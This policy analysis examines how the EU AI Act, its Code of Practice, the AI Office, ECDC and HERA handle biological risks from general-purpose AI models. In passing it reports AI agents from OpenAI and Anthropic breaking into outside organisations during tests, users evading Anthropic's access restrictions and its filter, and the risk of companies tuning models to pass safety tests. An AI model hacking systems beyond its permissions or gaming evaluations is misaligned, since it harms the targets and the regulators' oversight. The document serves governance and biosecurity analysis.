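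The provider's report to the AI Office is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office might therefore first see the detailed biological results three weeks after the public gets the model. The Code does not require the provider to wait for the AI Office's approval before release. AISI can find a problem earlier when a company gives it access before release.

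Providers may also remove material from the report if national security laws require them to. An American company might therefore have to withhold the most sensitive biological results from European officials.

#### Independent evaluators

Under the Code, a provider must have independent outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The exceptions are when the model counts as "similarly safe or safer", or when the provider has searched properly and found nobody qualified. A public call that stays open for 20 business days is one example of a proper search. A provider that finds nobody may continue, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision. This second exception could matter in biology, where qualified people are scarce.

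The evaluators must know the subject, protect confidential information, and be financially and operationally independent of the provider. The definition does not appear to exclude government bodies, so AISI's biological tests might count, though the Code does not state this. The provider would also need AISI's agreement to mention its work.

After a model's release, the provider should give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by up to 30 business days, or longer if publication would materially increase the risk. That exception would probably cover many detailed biological findings.

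The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Providers need to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on public scrutiny.

A provider must have someone senior oversee the process and someone manage the risk. A large provider is presumed to have met this part of the Code only if it assigns risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for dividing these roles.

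### Serious incidents

The Code sets deadlines for reporting harm to which a model directly or indirectly contributed. The deadlines apply even if the provider only reasonably suspects the connection.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
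| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for the initial report runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved in the incident. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

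These deadlines are too slow for an infectious disease. If cases doubled every three days, 10 patients would become about 100 in the ten days allowed after a death. Doctors would probably notice the outbreak without the provider's help, but the provider might hold records of what the user was trying to make. The delay could be much longer, because investigators might take weeks to connect an illness with an AI model. The report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to the competent national authorities. The Code does not name health agencies as recipients.

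A failed attempt may produce no incident report. If a provider notices a user persistently seeking help with a dangerous virus and closes the account before anyone is hurt, the Code would probably treat this as a *near miss*, an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. The provider should take near misses into account in its risk assessment, and may have to update its Model Report. But it faces no deadline of a few days to report the event, even though a warning about a biological threat is most useful before anyone falls ill.

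### Providers that do not sign

A company can refuse to sign the Code, but the Act still binds it. It must then show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" (Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). For example, it could design its own biological tests and reports and explain why they meet the same legal duties.

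According to CSET, regulators will assume that a company which follows the Code complies with the Act, so signatories face less paperwork and legal uncertainty. In July 2025 Meta said it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI expressed support. The Code still affects companies that don't sign it, because it gives the Commission an obvious standard to compare them against. For example, a non-signatory that skipped independent biological testing would have to explain what it had done instead.

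### The Commission's powers

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. For models released before the duties began, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Commission can now demand the documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* notes that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines. The AI Office can also evaluate a model, and investigators can interview employees. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that the AI Office gained 38 staff for enforcement and that the Commission opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

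The staff's workload will depend on how many models count as having systemic risk. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties. They warned that hundreds of models might cross the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to consider updating the threshold and to give providers a quick way to contest the presumption of systemic risk.

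Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a model provider to comply with its duties, to improve protections if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer to fix the problem.

If a provider of a general-purpose model ignores a measure the Commission requests, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 of the Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The 7% figure in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* is the maximum under the Act as a whole and applies to other breaches, such as banned uses of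 AI.

In the British example, a company refused to follow AISI's advice. In the EU, the Commission could use these powers to evaluate the model and require changes or keep it off the market. It would still need biologists who could show that the concern was "substantiated", and it would have to act quickly if the model was already public.

### The first requests for information

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the AI Office had sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the requests covered security, external evaluation, and how providers monitor the use of their models. All three subjects matter for biological risk, though the events that drew attention to the requests involved hacking.

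The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin, who had not independently verified Euronews' account, adds that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In mid-October the cases were still at the formal request stage, well short of a fine or a restriction.

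#### Whether the Act covers models before release

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents because they happened during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

The Commission has two possible grounds for applying these obligations to unreleased models. Article 55, as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires providers to address risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its use. The Commission also interprets "placing on the market" broadly. Its *General FAQ* includes some internal uses, such as processes essential to a product or service that the company offers to others. Neither ground clearly covers a model that a company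 has only tested.

If the lawyers are right, the AI Office might have no power to intervene until a company is ready to sell its model. Before then, the company's staff might use the model without its safeguards for months of biological research, and someone could steal it. Signatories to the Code promise to manage risks during development as well, but a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the Act.

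### How much to leave to providers

The Code requires good biological tests but lets each provider design its own. In October 2026 the research organisation GovAI examined the effects of this freedom in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. It found that the AI Office would struggle to compare providers' results, that providers consider special forms of access inconsistently, and that regulators see too little of how providers respond to new biological findings before and after release.

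GovAI is involved in the system it is criticising. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, lists it as a member of the group the AI Office has hired to monitor CBRN risks from AI. That gives GovAI relevant experience, but it may also benefit if the AI Office demands more evaluation.

Providers' uplift results are hard to compare when their studies recruit different kinds of participants. For example, two providers might each find that 30% of people complete a laboratory task with their model's help. If the first recruited beginners, of whom 10% succeed without AI, it would report that its model triples the success rate. If the second recruited biology graduates, of whom 20% succeed without AI, it would report that its model raises the rate by half. The choice of participants alone could make the first model seem far more dangerous. GovAI therefore recommends a standard format for reporting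 uplift.

GovAI also wants providers to evaluate the versions of their models that they offer through trusted access. The Code already requires a provider to describe each version of its model and that version's safeguards. But according to GovAI, most testing is done on the ordinary public version, and a biologist with trusted access may be using a model that refuses far fewer requests. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will depend on this kind of access, so the evaluations would be useful to it as well as to the AI Office.

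Another of GovAI's priorities is a process for monitoring biological risk after release, passing warnings to senior staff and reporting incidents. This process could fill the gap for near misses if it required providers to quickly report serious attempts at misuse. GovAI also recommends that providers publish or submit evidence on how well their safeguards resist biological misuse. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026) explains that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare.

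The remaining priority is to link each capability threshold to a specific response. If a company promises only "stronger safeguards" when a model reaches a certain tier, it can decide later what that means, perhaps just before a valuable release. If its framework instead specified that only vetted users would get certain biological functions, the AI Office could check whether the company had complied.

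There are good reasons to leave providers some freedom in choosing tests. Biological tests go out of date quickly. Models surpassed AISI's human baselines on several of them between early 2024 and mid-2025, so a test fixed in law one year might reveal little the next. If every company used the same questions, the answers could leak into training data and make models look more capable than they are. Companies could also tune their models to do well on the safety tests without making them safer.

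The Code is also meant to encourage more precise safeguards, such as those that reduce biosecurity risks without needlessly weakening a model's usefulness in medicine. A company that can block dangerous requests accurately should not have to adopt a cruder filter because its competitors use one. Small providers may need simpler procedures, and the Code allows them to report in less detail.

These arguments are stronger for designing tests than for reporting results. A provider could invent an entirely new uplift study and still disclose how many people took part, how experienced they were, how many succeeded with and without AI, and which safeguards were on. Without these details, the AI Office would have the same trouble interpreting a result that readers of AISI's viral recovery study have.

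Providers could adopt much of GovAI's advice now, but some depends on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years, which would make the first review due in mid-2027.

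## Where the EU AI Office gets its biological expertise

The AI Office has no pathogen laboratories, so it has to judge a provider's biological risk assessment from the provider's report, tests of the model and the advice of specialists, many of whom work outside the Office. The most important group is a consortium of research organisations that the Commission hired in early 2026 to work on CBRN risks. The AI Office can also consult a panel of independent experts, and it receives findings from the outside evaluators that providers engage.

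Much of the checking needs no laboratory. Suppose a provider reports that its model scored 40% on questions about failed virology experiments, too low to require extra safeguards, but the model then scores 65% on the AI Office's own private questions. Either the provider tested the model badly or the AI Office's questions are easier. If virologists score 35% on the provider's questions and 60% on the AI Office's, easier questions probably explain the gap. If they score 35% on both, the provider has probably underestimated its model.

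A biologist would still have to decide whether either set of questions covers the steps where people usually fail. The AI Office would have to commission an uplift study to find out whether the model helps people in a laboratory.

### The AI Office's own staff

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). These figures do not show how many are biologists. If the safety team divided its people equally among the Code of Practice's four risks, nine or ten would work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks combined.

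Soares explains that the Commission had only proposed adding another 38 people to the AI Office, and that the posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget. News reports that summer treated the increase as settled, and AP described the 38 as staff "who will begin monitoring AI companies". Forkast lists the proposed roles as technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, so the expansion may add few biologists or none.

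The AI Office's new Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, comes from the University of Oxford's computer science department. He will support the office's work on testing models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). His appointment strengthens the office's knowledge of AI, but the office still needs someone to assess the biology.

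Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office's safety and compliance teams had 72 staff in total in July 2026, some of whom may work on other parts of the AI Act.

### The scientific panel

The Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026. They advise the AI Office and national authorities, help develop tests and may evaluate models themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that they serve renewable two-year terms and that at least 80% must come from the EU and closely associated countries such as Norway.

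The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then use its enforcement powers or designate the model as having systemic risk. An alert could therefore subject a model that is good at biology to the heavier duties, even if it falls below the computing threshold.

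The panel can issue an alert by simple majority. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider if a third of its members agree, but the AI Office may refuse. Biologists would need their colleagues' support to use either power. If six of the 60 members specialised in biological risk, they would need 14 others to request information and, if everyone voted, 25 others to issue an alert.

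It is unclear how many members specialise in biology. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes their experience as covering frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact. A longer list from the University of Cambridge includes "cyber offence risks" and "provider cybersecurity" but not biology, although "misuse", which is also on the list, could include it. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) names Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist, as a member, but warns that its list of names needs checking.

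The panel's chair and secretariat choose a member to lead each task, taking account of expertise, conflicts of interest and security concerns, so a biologist could lead work on a biological question. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026, but the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists no biological subject for it, only loss of control over models, ways to monitor them, and AI that improves itself.

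Panel members may not work for AI providers or have contracts with them, and they must declare other interests that could affect their independence, including relevant circumstances of close relatives (European Commission (2025)). Before the appointments, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, argued that many of the best experts have some connection with industry, such as research grants or contracts to test models. It said the panel could still be impartial as a group if enough members had no such ties. A strict rule is probably most limiting in biology, where qualified people are scarce.

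### Outside evaluators

Providers engage the independent evaluators that the Code requires, so the AI Office relies partly on evaluators it did not choose. In July 2026 the Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence.

The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, says the experts responded positively but suggested clarifying some points, including the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may change as the field develops.

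Expertise and independence can conflict. A biosecurity organisation with excellent virology tests might get much of its income from AI companies, while a university laboratory with no such income might never have tested a model. If the AI Office added its scores for expertise and independence, an evaluator with 9 out of 10 for expertise and 3 for independence would tie with one that scored 6 on both. Requiring a minimum score for each would stop great expertise from making up for a serious conflict of interest.

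The AI Office is also considering *embedded evaluations*, in which outside evaluators have much the same access as employees to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period. In biology, they could see how an unreleased model performed without its safeguards, or how the company responded to a worrying result. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a workshop on the subject, which will be held in January 2027.

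The workshop will discuss who should grade these evaluators, what they should see and when a company may delay or censor their findings. It will also consider how to credit evaluators for confidential work, which matters in biology because an evaluator's most relevant experience may be in tests it cannot publish.

### The CBRN consortium

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the consortium that supports the AI Office on CBRN risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists its members and their specialities:

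| Organisation | Role | Speciality |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Leader | AI safety research and attempts to defeat safeguards |
| SecureBio | Partner | Biological threats |
| SaferAI | Partner | AI governance and risk modelling |
| GovAI | Subcontractor | Threat modelling |
| Nemesys Insights | Subcontractor | CBRN threats |
| Equistamp | Subcontractor | Building tests |

The work will last three years, so it should end around early 2029 unless the Commission extends it. The consortium and the AI Office will first hold workshops to model how someone might misuse AI. The resulting scenarios and thresholds will guide the choice of tests. For example, a scenario about a beginner might call for troubleshooting questions, and one about an expert for harder design tasks.

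The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires contractors to develop tests that are private to the Commission. They must also fit existing public tests into the same framework and write a standard procedure and template for reporting results. When the AI Office asks, they must try to defeat models' safeguards or run uplift studies. They will also brief the Commission regularly on new models, incidents and methods.

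SecureBio will supply its existing Virology Capabilities Test and write new tests for scenarios that current tests do not cover. It will also measure how well human experts perform, which would give the AI Office the virologists' scores it needed in the earlier example.

The contract's value is uncertain. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post by someone who works in EU procurement support, put the CBRN part at €1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* also put the whole six-part tender at €9.08 million. A July 2025 notice reproduced in licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) put the total at €9.33 million, so the value of the CBRN part may also have changed. All these figures are estimates from before the Commission chose the winners.

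If the €1.8 million estimate is about right, six organisations will share €600,000 a year for work on four kinds of weapon. AISI offered £950,000 for one year of outside help with chemical and biological tests alone. Laboratory studies could use up the EU money quickly. The American trial of novices offered its participants almost 24,000 hours of laboratory time in total, so any uplift study under the EU contract will probably have to be much smaller, or test written plans instead of laboratory work.

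No risk model, test or model assessment from the consortium appears to be public. Some of its work may never be published because the Commission wants the tests to be private. The Commission could still inform outsiders by publishing the reporting template and a general description of the scenarios, without revealing the test questions.

### The comparison with cyber security

For cyber security, the European Commission has given named roles to the EU's cyber security agency (ENISA) and to its own science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC). Under the Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ENISA will help it write guidance on how European organisations can get access to AI models with advanced cyber capabilities. ENISA and the JRC will also develop a secure platform for testing how well AI can help defend computer systems. The guidance and the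 platform are due by the end of 2026.

The platform will not check whether providers comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says that assessing a model's risks takes different skills and resources from assessing its usefulness to defenders. The AI Office uses contractors to assess risks in cyber security, as it does in biology. ENISA's new roles therefore mainly involve helping defenders use AI, and do not make it a second supervisor of AI companies.

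The Commission also plans to support an "EU evaluation capacity" from 2027, which would be closer to what the AI Office needs. It would test models and their safeguards independently, and give the AI Office a European alternative to the leading evaluators, most of which are outside the EU. It must cover cyber security, but the Commission has not required it to cover biology. The action plan mentions biology in a footnote as another area where people could misuse increasingly capable models. Under the plan, the new evaluators would also give early warnings about biotechnology.

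| | Cyber security | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors for testing under the AI Act | Yes; estimated at €2 million | Yes, shared with other CBRN risks; estimated at €1.8 million |
| EU evaluation capacity, planned for 2027 | Required | Possible |
| EU guidance on access to restricted models | Due by the end of 2026 | Not found |
| Platform for testing defensive uses | Due by the end of 2026 | Not found |
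| Public bodies with a named role in this work | ENISA and the JRC | Not found |

No known Commission document gives HERA, ECDC or the JRC a comparable role in biology. The action plan's chapter on testing advanced models does not mention HERA or ECDC, but this is weak evidence because the plan is about cyber security. The Commission may have made arrangements for biology elsewhere, or in private. The JRC helps the AI Office run the scientific panel's secretariat, but that job is administrative and covers every kind of risk.

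Biologists could use much of what the Commission is preparing for cyber security. European vaccine researchers, like Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, could lose access to restricted models. The Commission's cyber guidance should include plans for this, and similar guidance for biology would help European laboratories even if the health agencies never tested a model.

### Contractors or public agencies

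Contractors' main advantages are speed and specialised knowledge. SecureBio already had a virology test when it won the contract, and the US government had earlier hired it to develop biological tests. Britain's DSIT awarded SaferAI a contract worth about £64,000 in October 2025. Such organisations can bring lessons from one government to another. A public health agency starting from nothing would have to recruit people who understood AI, or take its own scientists away from disease surveillance.

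Governments that hire the same few organisations may make the same mistakes. If a virology test leaves out a laboratory skill that beginners often fail at, both American and European officials could misjudge how much a model helps. The AI Office would be more likely to notice the omission if specialists who had not helped write the test reviewed it.

Contractors can also have views on the policy they are helping to carry out. In July 2026 SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that her organisation and others had urged the Commission to use its new powers "actively and early". She also warned against neglecting biological risks just because there had been no visible "warning shot". These opinions are reasonable, but SaferAI is helping the AI Office decide what counts as dangerous, and a company facing a fine could cite SaferAI's campaigning to question the evidence. Health agencies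 have their own interests too, but they answer to public authorities and don't depend on winning contracts.

When the contract ends, the Commission can keep the tests and reports but not the people who wrote them. Anyone updating the tests would need to know why the contractors chose each question before replacing it. A public agency is more likely to keep that knowledge if its own specialists stay.

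Classified information is harder for the AI Office to obtain, whether it relies on contractors or public bodies. Governments can clear contractors to see it, but public bodies are more likely to have secure buildings and long-serving cleared staff. The members of the scientific panel sign declarations of confidentiality, but these do not replace security clearance. Working with HERA and ECDC would not necessarily solve the problem, because national defence and intelligence agencies hold most of the knowledge of weapons. The AI Office might need help from a member state's defence laboratory for a finding that depended on such knowledge.

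The AI Office should keep using contractors to write tests and employ a few permanent biologists to check the contractors' assumptions and maintain the tests. The biologists could also tell when to ask a health agency or defence laboratory about a result. They should start well before 2029, while the contractors are still there to explain their work.

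## What HERA and ECDC may do about AI-enabled biological threats

If someone used AI to make a pathogen and released it, the EU's health bodies could respond much as they would to any other outbreak. ECDC could assess the danger and advise governments, and HERA could help them obtain vaccines and treatments. Both can do less before anyone is ill, when the only sign of a threat may be a record of what a user asked an AI model. The company that runs the model might be the only one to see that record, and the Code of Practice does not list ECDC or HERA among those the company should tell.

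### ECDC's mission

*Regulation (EC) No 851/2004*, which the EU amended in 2022, gives ECDC the mission of identifying and assessing threats from communicable diseases, antibiotic-resistant infections and infections that patients catch in hospital. The mission covers these diseases whatever their origin, so ECDC could assess a virus that someone had altered with AI's help just as it could a naturally occurring one.

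ECDC can also start work on its own initiative when the cause of an illness is unknown, such as when people in two countries develop the same unexplained paralysis. If laboratories then find that a toxin is responsible, ECDC may continue only at the request of the national authorities.

The AI Office can already ask ECDC for advice. ECDC must give a scientific opinion on any matter within its mission when the Commission requests one, and the AI Office is part of the Commission. ECDC may refuse a request that does not explain the scientific question and why it matters to the EU. The Commission and ECDC agree a deadline for the opinion.

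Some questions would suit ECDC better than others. A developer might argue that its model's knowledge of a certain virus matters little because hospitals would notice an outbreak quickly. ECDC monitors how well health systems detect disease, so it could check that argument. ECDC would be less suited to judging whether a beginner could follow the model's laboratory instructions, because that is further from its mission. It coordinates a network of EU reference laboratories whose scientists might know the answer, but the network exists to support diagnosis and surveillance.

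ECDC could do other useful work without a change in the law. Every year it sends the EU institutions an evaluation of current and emerging health threats, which could cover the effects of AI. It also develops emergency exercises and supports biosecurity preparations. Unlike Britain's Exercise Pegasus, an ECDC exercise could start with a worrying result from a test of an AI model.

There are also reasons to limit ECDC's involvement. Working on AI would leave its scientists less time for current outbreaks. The regulation requires ECDC's opinions to be accessible, which suits advice about vaccines better than advice about which viruses a particular model performs best on.

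### HERA and the supply of countermeasures

*Regulation (EU) 2022/2371* (2022) notes that the Commission set up HERA as one of its own services by a decision of 16 September 2021. The Commission could give HERA an AI-related task by changing that decision, but it would need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments to change ECDC's mission.

HERA already plans for deliberate attacks. In July 2022 it made CBRN threats one of its three priorities, along with antimicrobial resistance and pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Tests of AI models could help it decide which threats in those categories to prepare for. If models were becoming much more helpful with one family of viruses, for example, HERA could check whether Europe had treatments for the diseases those viruses cause and enough factories to make them.

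HERA should be cautious about spending money on the basis of a model's test score alone, since a vaccine bought for that reason might never be used. The case for spending is much stronger if the virus it targets also threatens to cause a natural outbreak, since the vaccine would then be useful even without an AI-enabled attack.

The 2022 regulation lets member states and the Commission buy countermeasures together in advance, and taking part is voluntary. The Commission can also recognise a public health emergency, which makes it easier to develop, stockpile and jointly buy what the EU needs. A committee of independent experts advises it on whether to do so, and the Commission can invite specialists in the threat. If AI had played a part in an attack, those specialists could include someone who understood the AI model involved.

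### Threats that belong to other agencies

The 2022 regulation applies to serious health threats that could cross borders and might need a coordinated EU response. It covers biological, chemical, environmental and unknown threats, but has no separate category for AI. The table shows who assesses each kind of threat after an alert.

| Threat | Who assesses the risk |
|---|---|
| Infectious disease, including antibiotic-resistant and hospital infections | ECDC |
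| Threat of unknown origin | ECDC |
| Toxin or other biological agent unrelated to infectious disease | The European Food Safety Authority if the threat is within its mandate; otherwise usually the Commission |
| Chemical threat | The European Chemicals Agency or the EU's drugs agency, depending on the substance |
| Environmental threat | The European Environment Agency or the European Chemicals Agency |
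| Threat linked to a medicine or medical device | The European Medicines Agency |

Under the AI Act, a provider would assess a model's help with viruses and toxins under the same heading, CBRN risk. ECDC could advise the AI Office about a virus, but a toxin that does not come from an infectious disease is mostly outside its mission. If no agency is responsible, the Commission can produce its own assessment, and would then need to find toxicologists quickly, perhaps in a national defence laboratory.

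When a threat involves several kinds of expertise, the regulation requires the agencies to share relevant information if the agency assessing the threat asks for it, and the Commission may choose one to lead. These arrangements would help if someone used AI to design a toxin and put it in food. But they cover only health, food, chemical and environmental agencies, so the AI Office's colleagues in the Commission would have to bring it in separately.

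### Police, intelligence and national governments

Doctors cannot answer who was responsible for a deliberate release or whether the culprits have more of the material. When a threat comes from terrorism or crime, the agency assessing it must therefore cooperate with Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol supports national police forces and cannot arrest anyone itself.

A health agency would usually want to warn hospitals at once, while the police might want to keep the investigation secret from a suspect. Patient samples could also become evidence in a trial, so laboratories would need to record who had handled them.

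If a foreign state were responsible for an attack, much of the best information would come from intelligence services. EU law does not require a member state to supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A government could therefore tell its EU partners that an unusual virus was spreading without explaining why it suspected an attack.

Member states also keep control of their own health measures. They coordinate through the Health Security Committee, which has one representative from each country and a non-voting chair from the Commission. The committee tries to adopt guidance by consensus, but if it has to vote, it needs a two-thirds majority, or 18 of the 27 members. Neither the committee's guidance nor ECDC's advice is binding, so a national authority would have to decide whether to quarantine patients or close a laboratory.

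The committee could discuss AI before an emergency. It sets its own annual priorities and can form technical groups on particular subjects, with EU agencies as observers. A group on AI-enabled threats could agree which national officials should receive a warning from the AI Office. The group would need people from outside health ministries, because a health official warned about a suspicious laboratory may have no authority to inspect it.

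### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives an unusually detailed picture of what such a warning might contain. It describes five cases in which scientists used the company's Claude models for biology that could serve medical or harmful purposes. Three were about viruses: chikungunya, which mosquitoes spread; a dangerous form of bird flu; and the family that includes smallpox. The other two were about venoms and toxins.

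The users had bypassed Anthropic's restrictions on where people can use Claude. Anthropic banned their accounts but withheld their names, institutions and countries, saying that naming them could put them in danger. It did not claim that they intended harm.

*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the cases more dramatically, citing "bad actors" and research that could have led to biological weapons. The word "blocked" fits some cases better than others. Anthropic's safety filter stopped a request for help with a grant application for the chikungunya research. In the bird flu case, the filter limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, whose help the company judged mostly clerical. But Claude Opus 5 wrote a complete grant application for the smallpox-family research in about an hour, and the filter let most of the toxin work through.

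Anthropic designed the filter to allow work like the last three cases. It mainly stops novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and a broader filter would obstruct medical research. The aim of the smallpox-family application was to weaken a virus, and one of the toxin projects was a search for new painkillers. Knowing what weakens a virus can also help someone preserve or strengthen it, so a reader would need to understand the science and the laboratory to judge the danger.

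Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's judgement because it withheld the details they would need. The company also has an interest in its conclusion that developers should offer their most advanced biological capabilities through trusted access. However, the report contains admissions that reflect badly on the company. The group behind the first case regained access within days of the ban, and Claude later helped edit some of the chikungunya research.

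The report is better evidence that scientists want to use these models for sensitive work than that AI has brought anyone close to a weapon. Anthropic itself says the cases do not show an imminent threat. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This may be the report's most useful figure for a health agency.

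At that rate, if Anthropic reported every research effort it found to a health agency, the agency would receive about 425 reports a year from Anthropic alone. If one in ten deserved a closer look, its staff would have to read more than 380 harmless reports to find about 40 that mattered, and they might become less careful over time. Companies should therefore do some sorting first, using agreed criteria so that they do not decide alone what governments see.

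### Who would receive a similar report in the EU

Anthropic says it shared its findings on the first case with government authorities, but does not name them. It mentions no EU body in its account of the biological cases. Speaking in Dublin, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, responded to the report by calling for global rules on AI and acknowledging "cyber risks and bio risks", according to the Axadle Times. In her reported remarks, she did not say who in the EU should receive such findings.

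Suppose a similar case involved a virologist in an EU country. An AI company notices the virologist asking for help to make a virus spread more easily and closes the account. The virologist works for a respected institution and might be developing a vaccine.

The company would probably not have to report this as a serious incident, because nobody has been hurt. Anthropic's five cases would probably not have to be reported as serious incidents either, since Anthropic describes no release, accident or illness. At most, such cases would probably be near misses, which a provider does not have to report within days.

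The AI Office might therefore learn about the virologist only from an updated report on the model, or by asking the company for information. It could examine whether the company's safeguards had worked, but neither it nor ECDC could inspect the laboratory. ECDC visits member states to help them prepare for outbreaks. The national authorities responsible for laboratory safety or crime would have to carry out any inspection.

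The company could contact those authorities directly, and should do so in an urgent case. National police could act faster than the AI Office and could bring in Europol if the suspects worked in several countries. But a police officer might not know whether the research was dangerous, and an investigation could badly damage an innocent scientist's career. A national health agency or biosafety regulator could help the police decide whether they had reason to investigate.

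GovAI's proposed process for reporting biological risks after a model's release could determine who is told first. The most practical arrangement would be for a company to report serious cases to a national contact and the AI Office at the same time. The national authority could investigate the person involved while the AI Office examined the model. ECDC would need to be told only if the case involved an infectious disease and health services had something to prepare for.

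#### Confidentiality

The AI Office would have to protect the company's information before passing on a warning. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to respect the confidentiality of information it obtains under the Act, including trade secrets and material that affects national security. But the article does not affect the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. It would probably allow the AI Office to warn ECDC, but does not require it to.

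The AI Office could reduce the legal risk by sending each recipient only the information it needed. ECDC could assess how dangerous an altered chikungunya virus might be without knowing who had asked about it, which model had answered or how the company's safeguards worked. The police would need the person's name. HERA might need to know only the type of virus to check vaccine supplies.

With this approach, health experts can misjudge a warning that leaves out too much. "A user asked about making a virus more transmissible" could describe a student's essay or a laboratory plan. ECDC would want to know whether the user seemed to have a laboratory and samples of the virus, and whether the model's answers were any good. The AI Office would need a biologist to decide which of those details mattered before it removed the rest.

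Classified information would be harder to share. The EU has common security rules for handling it, which the Commission, ECDC and the Health Security Committee must already follow when they receive classified information in national preparedness reports. But those rules do not require national intelligence services to share what they have.

#### The early-warning system

The EU's Early Warning and Response System connects the Commission, ECDC and national health authorities. ECDC runs the system, but only a national authority or the Commission can enter an alert, so an AI company would have to persuade one of them to do so. The Commission could enter an alert about something the AI Office had found, although the Commission's health officials would probably make that decision.

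A threat must meet three conditions to justify an alert. First, it is unusual, potentially deadly or otherwise serious, or fast-growing, or it could overwhelm a country's response. Second, it affects or could affect more than one member state. Third, it requires or "may require" a coordinated EU response.

These conditions use the word "may" throughout, so an authority can enter an alert before anyone is ill. But the regulation requires a health threat to have emerged, and a model's ability to give dangerous advice probably does not count as one. The table applies the regulation's wording to four situations that the regulation does not mention, so the answers are inferences.

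| Situation | Could an authority enter an alert? |
|---|---|
| A test finds that a model gives good advice about a dangerous virus | Probably not, because there may be no virus for anyone to catch |
| A company suspects that a laboratory is making a virus more dangerous | Possibly, if there is good evidence that the virus exists and could escape |
| Someone has stolen the virus, or a laboratory worker may have caught it | Probably, if it could spread to another country and need an EU response |
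| Several patients have an unusual infection that could spread abroad | Yes, if it may need an EU response |

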